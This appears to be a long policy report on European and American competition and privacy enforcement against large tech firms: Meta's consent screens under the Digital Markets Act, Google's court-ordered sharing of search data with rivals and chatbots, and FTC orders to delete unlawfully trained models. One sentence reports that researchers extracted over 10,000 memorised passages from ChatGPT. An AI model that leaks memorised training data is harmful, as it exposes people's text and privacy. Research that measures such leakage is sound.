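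The Digital Markets Act (DMA) presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets thresholds for size and reach. It must offer the same service in at least three member states and have had either an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years running. A company that meets these thresholds can argue against designation, and the Commission can investigate and designate one that does not meet them. A designated company has six months to comply. Smaller firms have no duties under the DMA, so they have no compliance costs from it.

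Article 5(2) carries over the main idea of the German order. Without a user's consent, a gatekeeper may not:

- use personal data for advertising if it comes from people's use of other companies' services that run on the gatekeeper's platform
- combine personal data from a designated service with data from its other services or from other companies
- use personal data from a designated service in another service that it provides separately, or the other way round
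- sign people in to its other services in order to combine their data

The gatekeeper must offer a specific choice, and consent must meet the GDPR's standard. If someone refuses, the gatekeeper may not ask again for the same purpose within a year. Some of the GDPR's other legal bases still apply, such as a legal obligation or an emergency, but Article 5(2) does not mention legitimate interest, the basis AI developers generally prefer. A gatekeeper therefore cannot rely on legitimate interest for anything covered by the four prohibitions.

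### Meta's "pay or consent" model

In November 2023 Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users in the EU a choice between agreeing to personalised advertising based on all their data and paying a monthly subscription for a version without ads. The DMA's duties became binding in March 2024, and the Commission opened proceedings in *Case DMA.100055* (2024) on 25 March.

On 23 April 2025 the European Commission ruled that Meta had failed to offer a service that used less personal data, fined it €200 million and gave it 60 days to comply (Munch, 2025, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*). The decision covered only the period up to November 2024, when Meta added a free option with "less personalised" ads (SCL, *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*).

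The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide sales. A company that barely met the €7.5 billion turnover threshold could therefore be fined €750 million, and Meta is many times larger. EDRi's *Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* (2025) welcomed the Commission's decision against the two companies but doubted that such low fines would change their behaviour.

Meta has appealed. In *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA*, Lamb (2025), one of Meta's senior lawyers, calls the decision "incorrect and unlawful" and accuses the Commission of ignoring the 2023 judgment. The argument has some force, because the court did mention a fee and the DMA takes its definition of consent from the GDPR provisions that the court was interpreting. But the court allowed a fee only where necessary, and the DMA's preamble calls for a less personalised alternative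 of equivalent quality. The central dispute is whether a paid subscription without ads can count as that alternative.

The threat of further penalties seems to have mattered more than the fine. The Commission warned Meta in June 2025 that it could face daily fines (The Financial Express, *Meta to offer choices on personal Facebook and Instagram ads*, 2025). Meta made small changes that month and agreed to larger ones in December. In its compliance report, Meta (2026) says it disagreed with the Commission's interpretation but negotiated "to avoid significant fines".

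The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) describes the result as an effective choice between sharing all one's data for fully personalised ads and sharing less for more limited personalisation. It calls this the first such choice on Meta's networks, so the Commission apparently did not consider the November 2024 version an effective choice. Meta introduced the new screens in January 2026.

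### What users can refuse now

A Facebook user in Germany can now keep her account separate from Instagram, stop Meta from linking it to her visits to other companies' websites, and choose, without paying, ads that use less of her data. But she cannot stop Meta from recording what she does on Facebook itself.

How many people use these options depends partly on the design of the screens, which Meta still controls. *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), a step-by-step review of the January 2026 version by the European consumer organisation BEUC, found that Meta had made one clear improvement by removing a message that told people they were "all set" after they chose between paying and seeing ads. Because of that message, many people probably left before reaching the screen that offered less personalised ads.

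But the new version still asks first whether people want ads at all, and offers less personalised ads only to those who say yes. It also appears to keep each person's earlier setting, which for most was full personalisation. People who choose less personalised ads get ad breaks that interrupt their browsing. BEUC argues that Meta does not have to add these breaks just because it has less data. Meta may well need to show more ads if each is less valuable, but an irritating alternative still pushes people towards consent. BEUC has filed complaints against Meta's model since 2023, so its legal conclusions are those of an opponent, but anyone can check its description of the screens.

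When users withhold data from Meta's advertising system, competitors do not receive it. Article 5(2) can slow the growth of Meta's lead, but a new social network would still start with no user data. How much it slows that growth depends on how many people refuse consent, and the Commission said in December 2025 that it would collect evidence on this.

### Does the limit cover AI training?

In spring 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train AI models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. Users could object or make their posts private. The consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction, and the court refused on 23 May.

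The judges first accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest under the GDPR. Training needs large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise in full, and they saw no less intrusive method that would work as well. Meta planned to use only posts that search engines could already find, without direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and had told users how to object. The court recognised that the posts might contain sensitive details and information about children or other third parties, but did not think this outweighed Meta's interest. Ireland's data protection authority had reached a similar view.

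The court then held that "combining" data under Article 5(2) means bringing together data about one particular user. For example, an advertising system combines data if it links someone's recipes on Facebook with their holiday pictures on Instagram to learn that they like both cooking and Greece, but a training set that contains both posts among billions of others, without connecting them to each other, does not. The court stressed that this view was provisional, that there was no relevant case law, and that the urgent procedure had left no time for the cooperation with the Commission that the DMA provides for.

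The consumer association and privacy campaigners wanted Meta to ask for consent. One difficulty with the court's GDPR reasoning is that people who wrote old posts could hardly have expected this use. The Court of Justice gave weight to such expectations in 2023, when it doubted that product improvement could justify Meta's processing. But that case involved secret tracking across the web, which is more intrusive than reading what people chose to publish. The right to object also has a gap, since a user who objects to the use of her own posts does not remove what her friends have publicly written about her.

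The court's reading of Article 5(2) is more open to challenge. The text forbids combining personal data from one service with personal data from another, and does not require that the data concern the same person. The court's interpretation suits a rule against detailed personal profiles, the main concern of the German order. But the DMA's stated purpose is contestable and fair markets, and a rival AI developer is at the same disadvantage whether or not Meta has linked the recipes to the holiday pictures, because only Meta has both. The separate ban on using data from one service in another could also apply without any linking, if Meta's AI products count as separate services.

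If the Commission or the Court of Justice took the broader view, Meta would need people to opt in before it trained AI on data combined in this way. The GDPR clause on AI training now under negotiation would not by itself change that, because the consent requirement comes from the DMA.

Even the broader reading has limits. In *Regulating Gatekeeper AI and Data* (2023), Hacker, Cordes and Rochon considered Article 5(2) a significant restriction on AI training by gatekeepers, but expected the consent exception to weaken it in practice. They expected more from Article 6(2), which businesses on a gatekeeper's platform cannot waive. It bars gatekeepers from using those businesses' non-public data for purposes that include AI-based inference.

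### The enforcement record

The DMA has worked faster than the German case, which took more than five and a half years to close. Meta gave its users the January 2026 choice 22 months after the DMA's duties became binding. But the April 2025 fines against Apple and Meta, the first under the law, are still before the courts.

According to Pinsent Masons' *Court gives guidance on EU Digital Markets Act 'gatekeeper' designations*, the EU's General Court has mostly supported the Commission. It upheld the designations of TikTok's owner ByteDance and Meta's Messenger, but annulled Facebook Marketplace's because the Commission had not properly considered recent changes to the service. The Commission had already withdrawn that designation. In its first review of the DMA, the Commission concluded that the law remained fit for purpose and that it was too early to change it.

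*Cosmetic compliance* (2026), published on 17 November by the consumer group BEUC, summarises a year of evidence that BEUC had sent to the Commission. It concludes that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft all probably still break the law, and accuses Meta and Alphabet in particular of stalling on consent for the use of personal data. The Commission would have to prove these allegations, but they fit the history of Meta's consent screens, which Meta improved only under pressure and which led to further disputes after each change.

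Other critics think the law does too much harm for what it achieves. Euronews' *The EU's Digital Markets Act* (2026) used Apple's delay of new AI features for its assistant Siri to ask what measurable benefits consumers and company founders had received. The delay hurts iPhone owners, but Apple decides when to release its products and has an interest in blaming the rules. *How Will the EU DMA 'Pay or Consent' Decision Impact Meta's Business?*, from the International Center for Law and Economics, objects that the Commission is willing to disregard the economic harm that enforcement does to gatekeepers. But it is hard to reduce gatekeepers' power without some loss of revenue. The question about benefits is harder to answer, because a better consent screen does not show that any rival has gained customers.

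### Extending the rules to cloud computing

The Commission has also begun to apply the DMA to computing power. In November 2025 it opened investigations into Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, the two largest cloud services in the EU. Neither meets the usual tests of size and user numbers, so the Commission has to show that each is an important gateway with an entrenched position.

In June 2026, the Commission sent Amazon and Microsoft its preliminary view that AWS and Azure have many long-standing customers for whom switching is expensive, and that both services keep much of the new demand for AI computing within their own ecosystems (Stan, 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*). For example, a hospital that stores its records with Amazon may find it simplest to rent Amazon's AI tools as well.

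Designation would require the two companies to let customers move their data, to work with rival services and to stop favouring their own products. Amazon replied that the EU's Data Act already regulates the cloud and that further rules could deter investment in Europe. Microsoft described the European cloud sector as innovative.

On 2 October 2026 the decision was still a draft. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission planned to adopt it in November, but that the date could slip. The six-month compliance period starts only once the decision is final. An AI start-up could then leave Amazon or Microsoft more easily, but it would still have to rent chips, and five companies own most of the world's supply.

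## Orders that make Google share its search data

Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act can keep a gatekeeper from combining its data, but it does not make the gatekeeper share that data. Article 6(11) requires a gatekeeper that runs a search engine to share records of what people search for and click on with rival search engines. In 2025 an American court ordered Google to share similar records, after finding that the company had broken competition law. Google is fighting both requirements, and European rivals have so far received almost no data.

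### Why search records are valuable

Someone who types "jaguar" into a search engine may want the animal or the car, and the behaviour of earlier users helps the engine choose what to show. If most of them skipped the first three results and clicked on the fourth, the fourth probably belongs higher up. If they returned to the results after a few seconds, the page probably wasn't what they wanted. And if many people typed "jaguar" and then "jaguar habitat" without clicking anything in between, the longer query would make a good suggestion for the next person.

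The records also help a company decide which web pages to collect. A search engine answers from an index, a stored catalogue of pages that its software, called a crawler, has visited. Visiting the whole web is expensive, and many large websites admit only a few search companies' crawlers. Nearly all of them admit Google's because they need to appear in its results. PPC Land, a marketing news site that published a long account of the Commission's reasoning, explains that a rival could use Google's records to find pages that people click on but its own index lacks.

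A large search engine's lead is greatest for rare queries. Suppose that a million people a month search for the weather and 20 search for the opening hours of a village museum. An engine with 90% of the market, roughly Google's share, gets the museum query 18 times a month. An engine with 5%, roughly the share of Microsoft's Bing, gets it once a month, and an engine with 0.1% gets it about once every four years. Even the smallest engine gets 1,000 weather searches a month, enough to reach the flat part of the learning curve that Hagiu and Wright describe, but it has almost no data on the museum query.

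Rare queries also make up most of the distinct queries that a search engine receives. Over 13 months, 80 to 90% of the distinct queries that Google received worldwide each came from only one user.

AI chatbots also need search because a language model learns from texts collected before some date and can reproduce them inaccurately. To answer a question about today's train strike, a chatbot sends a query to a separate search component, which finds relevant pages and passes them to the model. Developers call this grounding. The search component crawls, indexes and ranks pages much as an ordinary search engine does, so better click records would improve it in the same way.

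Most of Google's challengers, both search engines and chatbots, depend at least partly on syndication, which means they send their users' queries to a larger search company and use its results. One unnamed company told the Commission it was building its own engine to answer about 80% of its traffic and would still buy results for the rest.

The Commission believes that ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Vibe have innovative language models, but that Google's chatbots are better at finding things on the web because of Google's search records. The records may give Google that advantage, but a company can enter the chatbot business without them. ChatGPT didn't have them when it became one of the most widely used products in the world.

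### Google's first offer

Google had to comply with Article 6(11) from 7 March 2024, and it opened a licensing programme the day before. To protect privacy, Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text within 13 months. It would probably have left out a search such as "damp rented flat asthma leuven", because 30 signed-in users are unlikely to have typed those exact words in that order. Google also withheld figures on how often people saw or clicked a result unless at least five signed-in users had seen it.

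These thresholds removed between 90 and 100% of unique queries but only 30 to 40% of all searches, because a small number of popular queries make up so much of the traffic. Rivals could buy data on common searches, such as those about the weather, which they needed least, but not on rare ones, such as those about a museum.

The remaining data was also old and lacked detail. Google released it once a quarter, so it was four and a half months old on average when it reached a buyer. It gave totals and averages for each result and showed location only by country. Google refused to license it to AI chatbot providers.

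The price ranged from €1.50 to €9 per thousand queries, depending on the buyer's revenue. At those rates, the full European data for one quarter cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million. A search engine with annual revenue of €40 million would have paid about €6.4 million a year, or 16% of that revenue.

Just one company took a licence, and it acquired only a small sample of the data. The low demand doesn't show which terms put buyers off, but Google set all of them.

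The Commission told Google in December 2023 that the proposal needed work, and spent two years in talks with the company. In March 2025 it asked for one week of Irish search data so that it could run its own test of the privacy method. It gained proper access in July and found inconsistencies. The replacement it received in September contained further errors. The Commission said that Alphabet, Google's parent company, "has frequently provided delayed and incomplete replies".

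On 27 January 2026 the Commission opened specification proceedings, which by law must finish within six months. They end in a binding description of how a company must carry out a duty it already has. They do not establish whether the company broke the law and cannot lead to a fine.

### What the Commission ordered in July 2026

The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced the result on 16 July, together with a separate decision on AI assistants for Android phones. Google must anonymise and share the same search data it collects to improve its own engine, but it does not have to share its algorithms.

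| | Google's 2024 offer | The July 2026 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Search engines, but not AI chatbots | Search engines and AI chatbots that search the web |
| Form of the data | Quarterly totals and averages | Individual search records |
| Age on delivery | 4.5 months on average | As fresh as is feasible, but at least 7 days |
| Unique queries lost to the main text filter | 90–100% | 10–20% |
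| Finest location | Country | Region |
| Price | €1.50–€9 per thousand queries | Google's extra costs plus a limited return |
| Longest access | 3 years | 5 years |

The data covers what people typed, which results they saw and in which position, what they clicked, how soon they came back, and how long they looked at or hovered over each part of the page. It includes searches that produce AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's ordinary results, and the first query of each conversation in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. The Commission considers Gemini, Google's main chatbot, to be another way into Google Search, but left the terms for sharing Gemini data to later talks. The lack of terms for Gemini will matter more as people move from search boxes to chatbots.

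Google must also share data on where advertisements appeared and how users responded to them, but not the web addresses the advertisements led to. Without this data, a rival could misinterpret the clicks. The Commission gives the example of the abbreviation "odm", which can refer to hockey results or to a type of manufacturer. If 70% of users click on a hockey advertisement, 10% on an ordinary hockey result and 20% on a page about manufacturing, a rival that sees only the clicks on ordinary results would think that most people wanted manufacturers.

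#### Anonymisation

Google has to process the records every day in four steps. It first deletes account names, internet addresses, device numbers and the exact time of each search, keeping only the date.

It then filters the text using software that divides each query into single words, but treats a full name, a street address or a phone number as one unit. A query passes only if each unit appeared in the searches of more than 50 signed-in users over 13 months. "Damp rented flat asthma leuven" would pass, because many people have used each of the five words, even if nobody else has put them together. If the woman added her landlord's full name, the query would fail unless more than 50 people had searched for that name. Google also drops about the longest 5% of queries in each language.

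The third step concerns the details attached to a query. At least 1,000 signed-in users must have searched on the same day in the same language, from the same region (roughly 150,000 to 800,000 inhabitants) and on the same type of device. If there are too few, Google replaces the region with the country, and if there are still too few, it removes the query. Google also turns exact viewing times into broad ranges.

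Finally, Google may link a person's queries only when one clearly develops from another, and never more than three in a row. A rival can see that somebody changed "jaguar" to "jaguar habitat", but not what else that person looked up that evening.

#### Contracts and audits

The rest of the protection comes from contracts. A recipient must keep the data in a separate computing environment, where nobody can combine it with other data, and delete it after 13 months. It may not pass the data on or try to identify anyone. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a guide to the decision, an independent auditor must approve the arrangements before the recipient gets any data, then check them again within six months and every year after that. The auditor also checks that the recipient has credible plans to invest in its own search technology.

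#### Price and duration

Alphabet wanted a price based on what the data is worth to buyers, as with licences for patents essential to an industry standard. It had no obvious market price to use, and its internal models produced totals as high as $20–25 billion. Rival companies replied that Google would collect the records anyway as a by-product of running a search engine.

The Commission chose a price based on cost. Google may recover what it spends on preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return no higher than its average cost of capital. Except in unusual circumstances, it may not charge for having collected the data. Basing the price on cost seems the better reading of a law meant to open up the market, because a price based on the data's value would rise as Google became more dominant, which is when rivals would most need help.

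Each recipient can have the data for up to five years from the day it gains access, while Google must offer it for as long as its search engine remains designated under the DMA. The time limit and the seven-day delay are meant to push recipients to build something of their own. Recipients may not use the data to reproduce Google's results systematically.

#### Chatbots and the ban on training

Alphabet argued that chatbots are virtual assistants, not search engines. It claimed, among other reasons, that they cannot handle queries in which someone types a website's name just to get there. The Commission replied that EU law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject, whatever form the answer takes. Chatbots also provide links when people ask for them.

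A chatbot company may use the data to train ranking and retrieval models and to choose better pages for its chatbot to read before answering (grounding). It may not train a general-purpose model on the data, so OpenAI could not use Google's records to train the language model that writes ChatGPT's answers. Before releasing a system trained on the data, a company must test that the system does not repeat records in a way that could expose someone.

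The ban protects the people who made the searches, since a general-purpose model can memorise its training data and end up in thousands of products. It also means the decision doesn't reduce Google's lead in training data, because Google may use its own search records for its models as far as other laws allow, while its rivals get no equivalent.

### The dispute over privacy

Google objects in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that businesses most Europeans have never heard of would receive their private searches, poorly anonymised and "without user knowledge or consent". It argues that data counts as anonymous under the GDPR only if identifying people is practically impossible, and that Google must meet this standard before sharing the data. A contract cannot make identifiable data anonymous, because a recipient could break the contract without anyone noticing.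 Most recipients would also have their own search records, often about the same people.

The Commission disagrees on two points. It believes that technical measures and contracts together can make data anonymous, a view it also expresses in a draft guideline written with the European Data Protection Board. It also holds that Article 6(11) protects the person who searches, not the person named in the query. If someone looks up the footballer Kylian Mbappé, Google has to hide who searched but may leave Mbappé's name in the record. The GDPR still protects Mbappé, and the company that receives the record becomes responsible for complying with that law.

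Sharing these queries is harder to accept for a doctor or a landlord whose name 51 people have looked up than for a footballer, since neither the doctor nor the landlord will know which companies now hold the queries. The data protection authorities could act on their behalf, but the problem remains that, as Viljoen described, one person's search reveals something about another.

In April, Alphabet told journalists that its security team had needed less than two hours to link search queries back to named people, in some cases with details as sensitive as a pregnancy. The Commission found this misleading because Alphabet had run its tests for at least two months, with 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and a great deal of computing power, and without any of the security controls that the contracts require. Alphabet's examples were carefully chosen worst cases, and it had not shown that an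 attacker could pick out a particular person, identify people at random with much success, or identify large numbers of them.

The timing weakens Alphabet's claim further, because the draft in April required groups of only 50 users with the same language, region and device, while the final decision requires 1,000. Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* notes that the Commission also dropped the exact time of each query. An attacker could match those times with another record of when somebody was online, which could help identify that person.

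The Commission's own experts tried to work out which separate queries came from the same person. Such links can reveal who a user is, as they did in 2006, when AOL published search logs under code numbers and journalists identified a user by reading all the searches under one number. For queries on related topics, the experts' success rate in a group of 1,000 was as low as 10%. They did little better than guessing on unrelated queries, which an attacker would need to link to build a profile.

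These tests have weaknesses too. They focused on English-language searches made on the same day, and the experts' report in one place gave a success rate of 20% when the correct figure was about 50%. The Commission calls that a clerical error about the size of the group.

Wolters Kluwer's commentator thinks the final version is a real improvement but is not sure that it satisfies the GDPR, and sees no other standard that could apply. The main gap is in the text filter, because a query made up entirely of common words can still be unique and identify someone. The woman in Leuven is probably safe, because thousands of others share her language, region and device, and the recipient cannot see her other searches. A query that mentions a rare job, a small village and an illness would be riskier.

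Alphabet proposed instead to replace each rare query with the most similar common one. This would have turned "bus from dundrum to red cow" into "dundrum to red cow", losing the fact that the person wanted a bus. The Commission calculated that, over 13 months, fewer than 10% of unique queries would have kept their original wording. More privacy for searchers makes the data less useful to rivals, so Google benefits from the option that protects searchers most. This gives Google a motive to exaggerate the privacy risk, but the risk could still be real.

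### Alphabet's campaign during the consultation

The Commission published its draft on 16 April 2026 and received more than 140 responses by 1 May. It later used its powers to ask Alphabet what the company had done in the meantime, and included what it learned in the decision.

Alphabet contacted more than 60 academics, think tanks, advertisers, publishers and associations. In a one-page graphic sent to at least 15 of them, it warned that search data would be released "in the wild" and described the planned anonymisation as "name scrubbing". The graphic included a code that linked directly to the consultation. At least 10 others received a similar leaflet about risks to advertisers. The Commission called the material "partial, distorted and biased" because it left out that only audited companies under contract would receive any data.

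At least 30 of the people and groups that Alphabet approached later responded to or contacted the Commission, and most expressed views close to Alphabet's. Some showed the company their drafts first. At least 18 respondents had a recent connection with Alphabet through funding, membership, employment or something similar. Alphabet confirmed it had paid several respondents for taking part.

Companies commonly ask their allies for support, and the Commission did not accuse Alphabet of breaking any rule. Paying people to take part is harder to defend, at least when those reading the responses don't know about the payment. A regulator consults to find out what people outside the dispute think, and this campaign made some of Alphabet's own views look like outsiders' views. The published account comes from the Commission, which now has to defend the decision in court, but the account rests largely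 on Alphabet's written answers.

Alphabet complained in turn that the Commission had relied on "self-interested third parties". Some third parties certainly were self-interested, since companies that want cheap data from Google have as strong a reason to lobby as Google has to refuse. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), a research centre at Georgetown University that belongs to neither camp, called the draft an "important first step" and suggested changes to its scope, its anonymisation and the way companies would receive the data.

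The campaign did not amount to regulatory capture. The Commission says it judged each response on its merits, and it rejected Alphabet's position on the price, the anonymisation method and the exclusion of chatbots. Alphabet did win some changes. For example, the seven-day delay replaced a plan for daily sharing, and the Commission dropped a requirement to build a live connection through which rivals could draw new data. Technical arguments supported both changes, and it is hard to tell how much the campaign added.

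### The American case

The United States Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google in 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. Google had paid Apple, Samsung, browser makers and others to make its search engine the default, spending more than $26 billion in 2021 alone. The deals deprived rivals of users and of the search records they needed to improve.

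Mehta decided on the remedies on 2 September 2025. He refused the government's request to make Google sell Chrome, its browser, which brings many searches to its engine. Google may still pay for default placement, but no longer through exclusive contracts. This limit covers its Gemini app as well as its search engine.

Google must also give "qualified competitors" a snapshot of certain information about its search index, and some of the records of user behaviour that it uses to rank results. As in Europe, the price depends on the cost of providing the data, not its value. Unlike the European decision, the American order leaves out advertising data but requires Google to syndicate search results to competitors for a limited time, so that a new company can offer a decent service while it builds its own search engine.

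The two systems also differ in who decides which companies qualify. In the United States, the government enforcers who brought the case approve competitors, with advice from a technical committee. The enforcers consider data security, national security and whether the company has a real plan to compete. In Europe, Google reviews applications against fixed criteria, including whether a dangerous foreign government controls the applicant. Wolters Kluwer's commentator considers this "wholly inappropriate", because a private company lacks the intelligence and diplomatic contacts to make such a judgment. The European system also gives Google the first say on its own competitors, though the Commission can check how it uses that power.

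When Google appealed, its head of regulatory affairs argued that people use Google because they want to and that the judge underestimated competition from well-funded start-ups (Mulholland, 2026, *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*). In a later brief, Google argued that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*).

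The enforcers also appealed, because they think the remedies are too weak. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) describes their request to stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others. According to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states warned that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

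An appeal does not by itself suspend an order of this kind. When Google appealed in January 2026, it asked the court to pause the duties to share data and syndicate results, but not the contract limits, so those limits apply now. The data-sharing duties are much less certain, both because of that request and because the parties still disagree about what the order means in practice. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*, from October, reports that Google accuses the enforcers of demanding measures that go further than the judge intended.

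The American duty to share data also depends on the finding that Google broke the law, and would end if the appeals court overturned that finding. The European duty comes from a statute and requires no such finding. Even if Google got the July decision annulled, Article 6(11) would still apply, and the Commission would have to specify again how Google must comply.

### Who gains from the European terms

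To get the European data, a company must have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. It must also either have offered a search service there for two years in a row, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. Alphabet wanted a higher user minimum, but the Commission pointed out that Article 6(11) gives "any" search engine the right to the data.

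These conditions keep out shell companies that only want the data. They also keep out a small team with a good idea and €5 million, as Wolters Kluwer's commentator objects. On a literal reading, they exclude some well-funded companies too. For example, a company that is three years old and launched its search service last year doesn't yet qualify, because it is too old for one route and too new for the other.

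OpenAI has many times the required number of users. It is too old to qualify as a new entrant, but ChatGPT's search function, launched in October 2024, has now passed the two-year mark. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) lists OpenAI first among the companies to which Google would have to open its data. Microsoft could also apply for Bing. The right to Google's data, which is meant to weaken one of the world's largest companies, may therefore be most useful to a few others of similar size.

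The way recipients share Google's costs also favors larger companies. Each recipient pays for its own connection and an equal share of the common costs, which is a heavier burden for smaller recipients. Google's first offer, by contrast, charged small buyers less per query. The data should cost much less overall than before, so a small search engine may still be better off, but it also has to pay for the audits and the separate computing environment.

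Smaller companies benefit from a rule that lets Google charge an extra margin to recipients that meet the DMA's size thresholds for gatekeepers, but never to small and medium-sized ones. OpenAI's valuation is high enough that it could have to pay this margin.

Money and staff also affect what a company can do with the data. A list of popular pages is useful to a company that can afford to crawl and store them. A small search engine that syndicates nearly all its results from Bing would first have to build an index, with five years to do it before its access ran out. The Commission expects companies that don't qualify to benefit somewhat, because recipients may offer them better syndicated results. Those companies would then depend on a different supplier, perhaps on better terms.

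Still, strengthening OpenAI or Microsoft would reduce Google's power in search, and several large competitors are better for users and websites than one. Privacy-focused and environmental search engines such as Qwant and Ecosia could also gain, if they can afford the costs. But the decision is more likely to replace a monopoly with a small group of large companies than to open the market to everyone.

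Better data will not bring in users by itself, either. PPC Land cites a July 2026 University of Antwerp analysis, which found that other DMA measures had moved about six million Europeans to the Firefox browser while Google kept roughly 90% of the search market. Most people use whatever search engine their phone or browser starts with. A rival with results as good as Google's would still have to persuade them to switch, or pay Apple more than Google does to be the default.

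### What Google has delivered so far

The decision required Google to set up an application form and a web page for interested companies by the end of August 2026, and to provide model contracts, test samples and an estimate of its costs by September. It set a deadline of November for the full data set and January 2027 for the final price and the start of sharing. Until then, rivals can expect paperwork and samples at most. The only European data Google is known to have licensed under Article 6(11) is the small sample from its first programme.

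Google has good reasons to be slow. The owner of an ordinary patent wants as many paying customers as possible, so the law mainly has to stop it from charging too much. But Google would rather have no customers for its search data because, as Wolters Kluwer's commentator points out, it earns next to nothing from each one and strengthens a competitor every time it signs one up. The decision allows more time if Google fails to propose a suitable way of calculating the price, and provides no access in the meantime.

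In late September, Google challenged both July decisions at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg (Telecompaper, *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*). The company objected to sharing "people's private search history" in a statement quoted in Schwartz (2026), *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*. That is an exaggeration, since recipients can never see more than three linked queries from one person.

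Google also asked the court to suspend the search data decision until it rules, which can take years. The company's main reason, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026), is that the harm from sharing the data could not be undone. This concern has some merit, because Google cannot take back what a rival has already learned from the data, and nobody can make a leaked search private again. But a suspension would also do lasting harm. Google would go on collecting nine out of ten searches while its rivals waited, and AI companies are choosing now whether to build their own search engines or rent someone else's. No ruling on the request had been reported by early December 2026, a month before the first data is due.

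## Orders to delete data and the models trained on it

A company that has trained a system on someone else's data keeps what the system learned even if it later gives the data back, and even if it took the data illegally. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began ordering companies to destroy both illegally obtained data and the algorithms they had built from it. Lawyers call this remedy model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement.

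### What survives when the data is gone

Suppose a photo app trains a face-recognition model on its users' pictures without permission. During training, software compares the model's guesses with the right answers and adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, so that the model makes fewer mistakes. The finished model consists mainly of these weights. It doesn't need the training pictures to recognise a new face, so the company can delete every photo and keep selling the model.

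Losing the photos still harms the company, because it can't train its next model on them. But *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) points out that the company can use the old model to help build the new one, for example by generating artificial training images. Some models also memorise parts of their training data. Google researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 passages word for word.

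A fine leaves the model in place, and the regulator has to guess how large the fine should be. If the model earns $10 million a year, a $5 million fine costs the company six months of revenue. In 2019 Google paid $170 million over children's data on YouTube, and Facebook paid $5 billion over a wider set of privacy violations. In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021), Chopra objected that the FTC had let both companies keep technology they had improved with illegally obtained data. Deleting the model ends the company's benefit from it, and the regulator doesn't have to estimate what that benefit is worth.

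### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

Cambridge Analytica was the first company to receive such an order, in November 2019. It had shut down the year before, so the order had little practical effect. But later orders used the same wording, which covered any algorithm that came "in whole or in part" from the Facebook data.

#### Everalbum

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company turned on face recognition by default in 2017 and later told users that it would not apply the feature unless they chose it, but most users couldn't turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition, which it sold to businesses. It promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them.

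The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in May 2021, gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The company had 90 days to delete any model developed with biometric data from users of its Ever app, along with the numerical descriptions it had made of faces without express consent. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid no penalty.

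The company had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. For 20 years the FTC may demand records with ten days' notice, interview staff who agree, and send investigators posing as customers. But the order did not require an independent expert to inspect the company's models. The public would not normally have seen the compliance report, though the FTC agreed to publish it after a request described in the World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*.

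In that report, Paravision, formerly Everalbum, confirmed the deletions. It had closed the app in September 2020, before the settlement, and said it now trained its products on public datasets, photos of consenting employees and images bought from suppliers. It also described its technology as among the highest ranked in the world. The order therefore took away the company's models but did not remove it from the market. Paravision had to find other data, which is a fair result if its account is accurate, but outsiders have only the company's word that it did not use the old models to build the new ones.

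#### WW and Kurbo

WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The FTC accused them of violating COPPA, the American law on children's online privacy, by collecting children's personal information without their parents' permission. In March 2022 the companies agreed to delete the data illegally collected from children under 13, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. They also had to report on their compliance, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. The FTC's complaints in these cases give few details about the models, so it is hard to tell how much the companies lost.

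#### Rite Aid

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023) describes how the system wrongly flagged customers, particularly women and people of colour. The settlement banned Rite Aid for five years from using the technology for surveillance. The company had to delete the images and any algorithms made from them, and tell third parties that had received the images to do the same. Its chief executive had to certify compliance every year.

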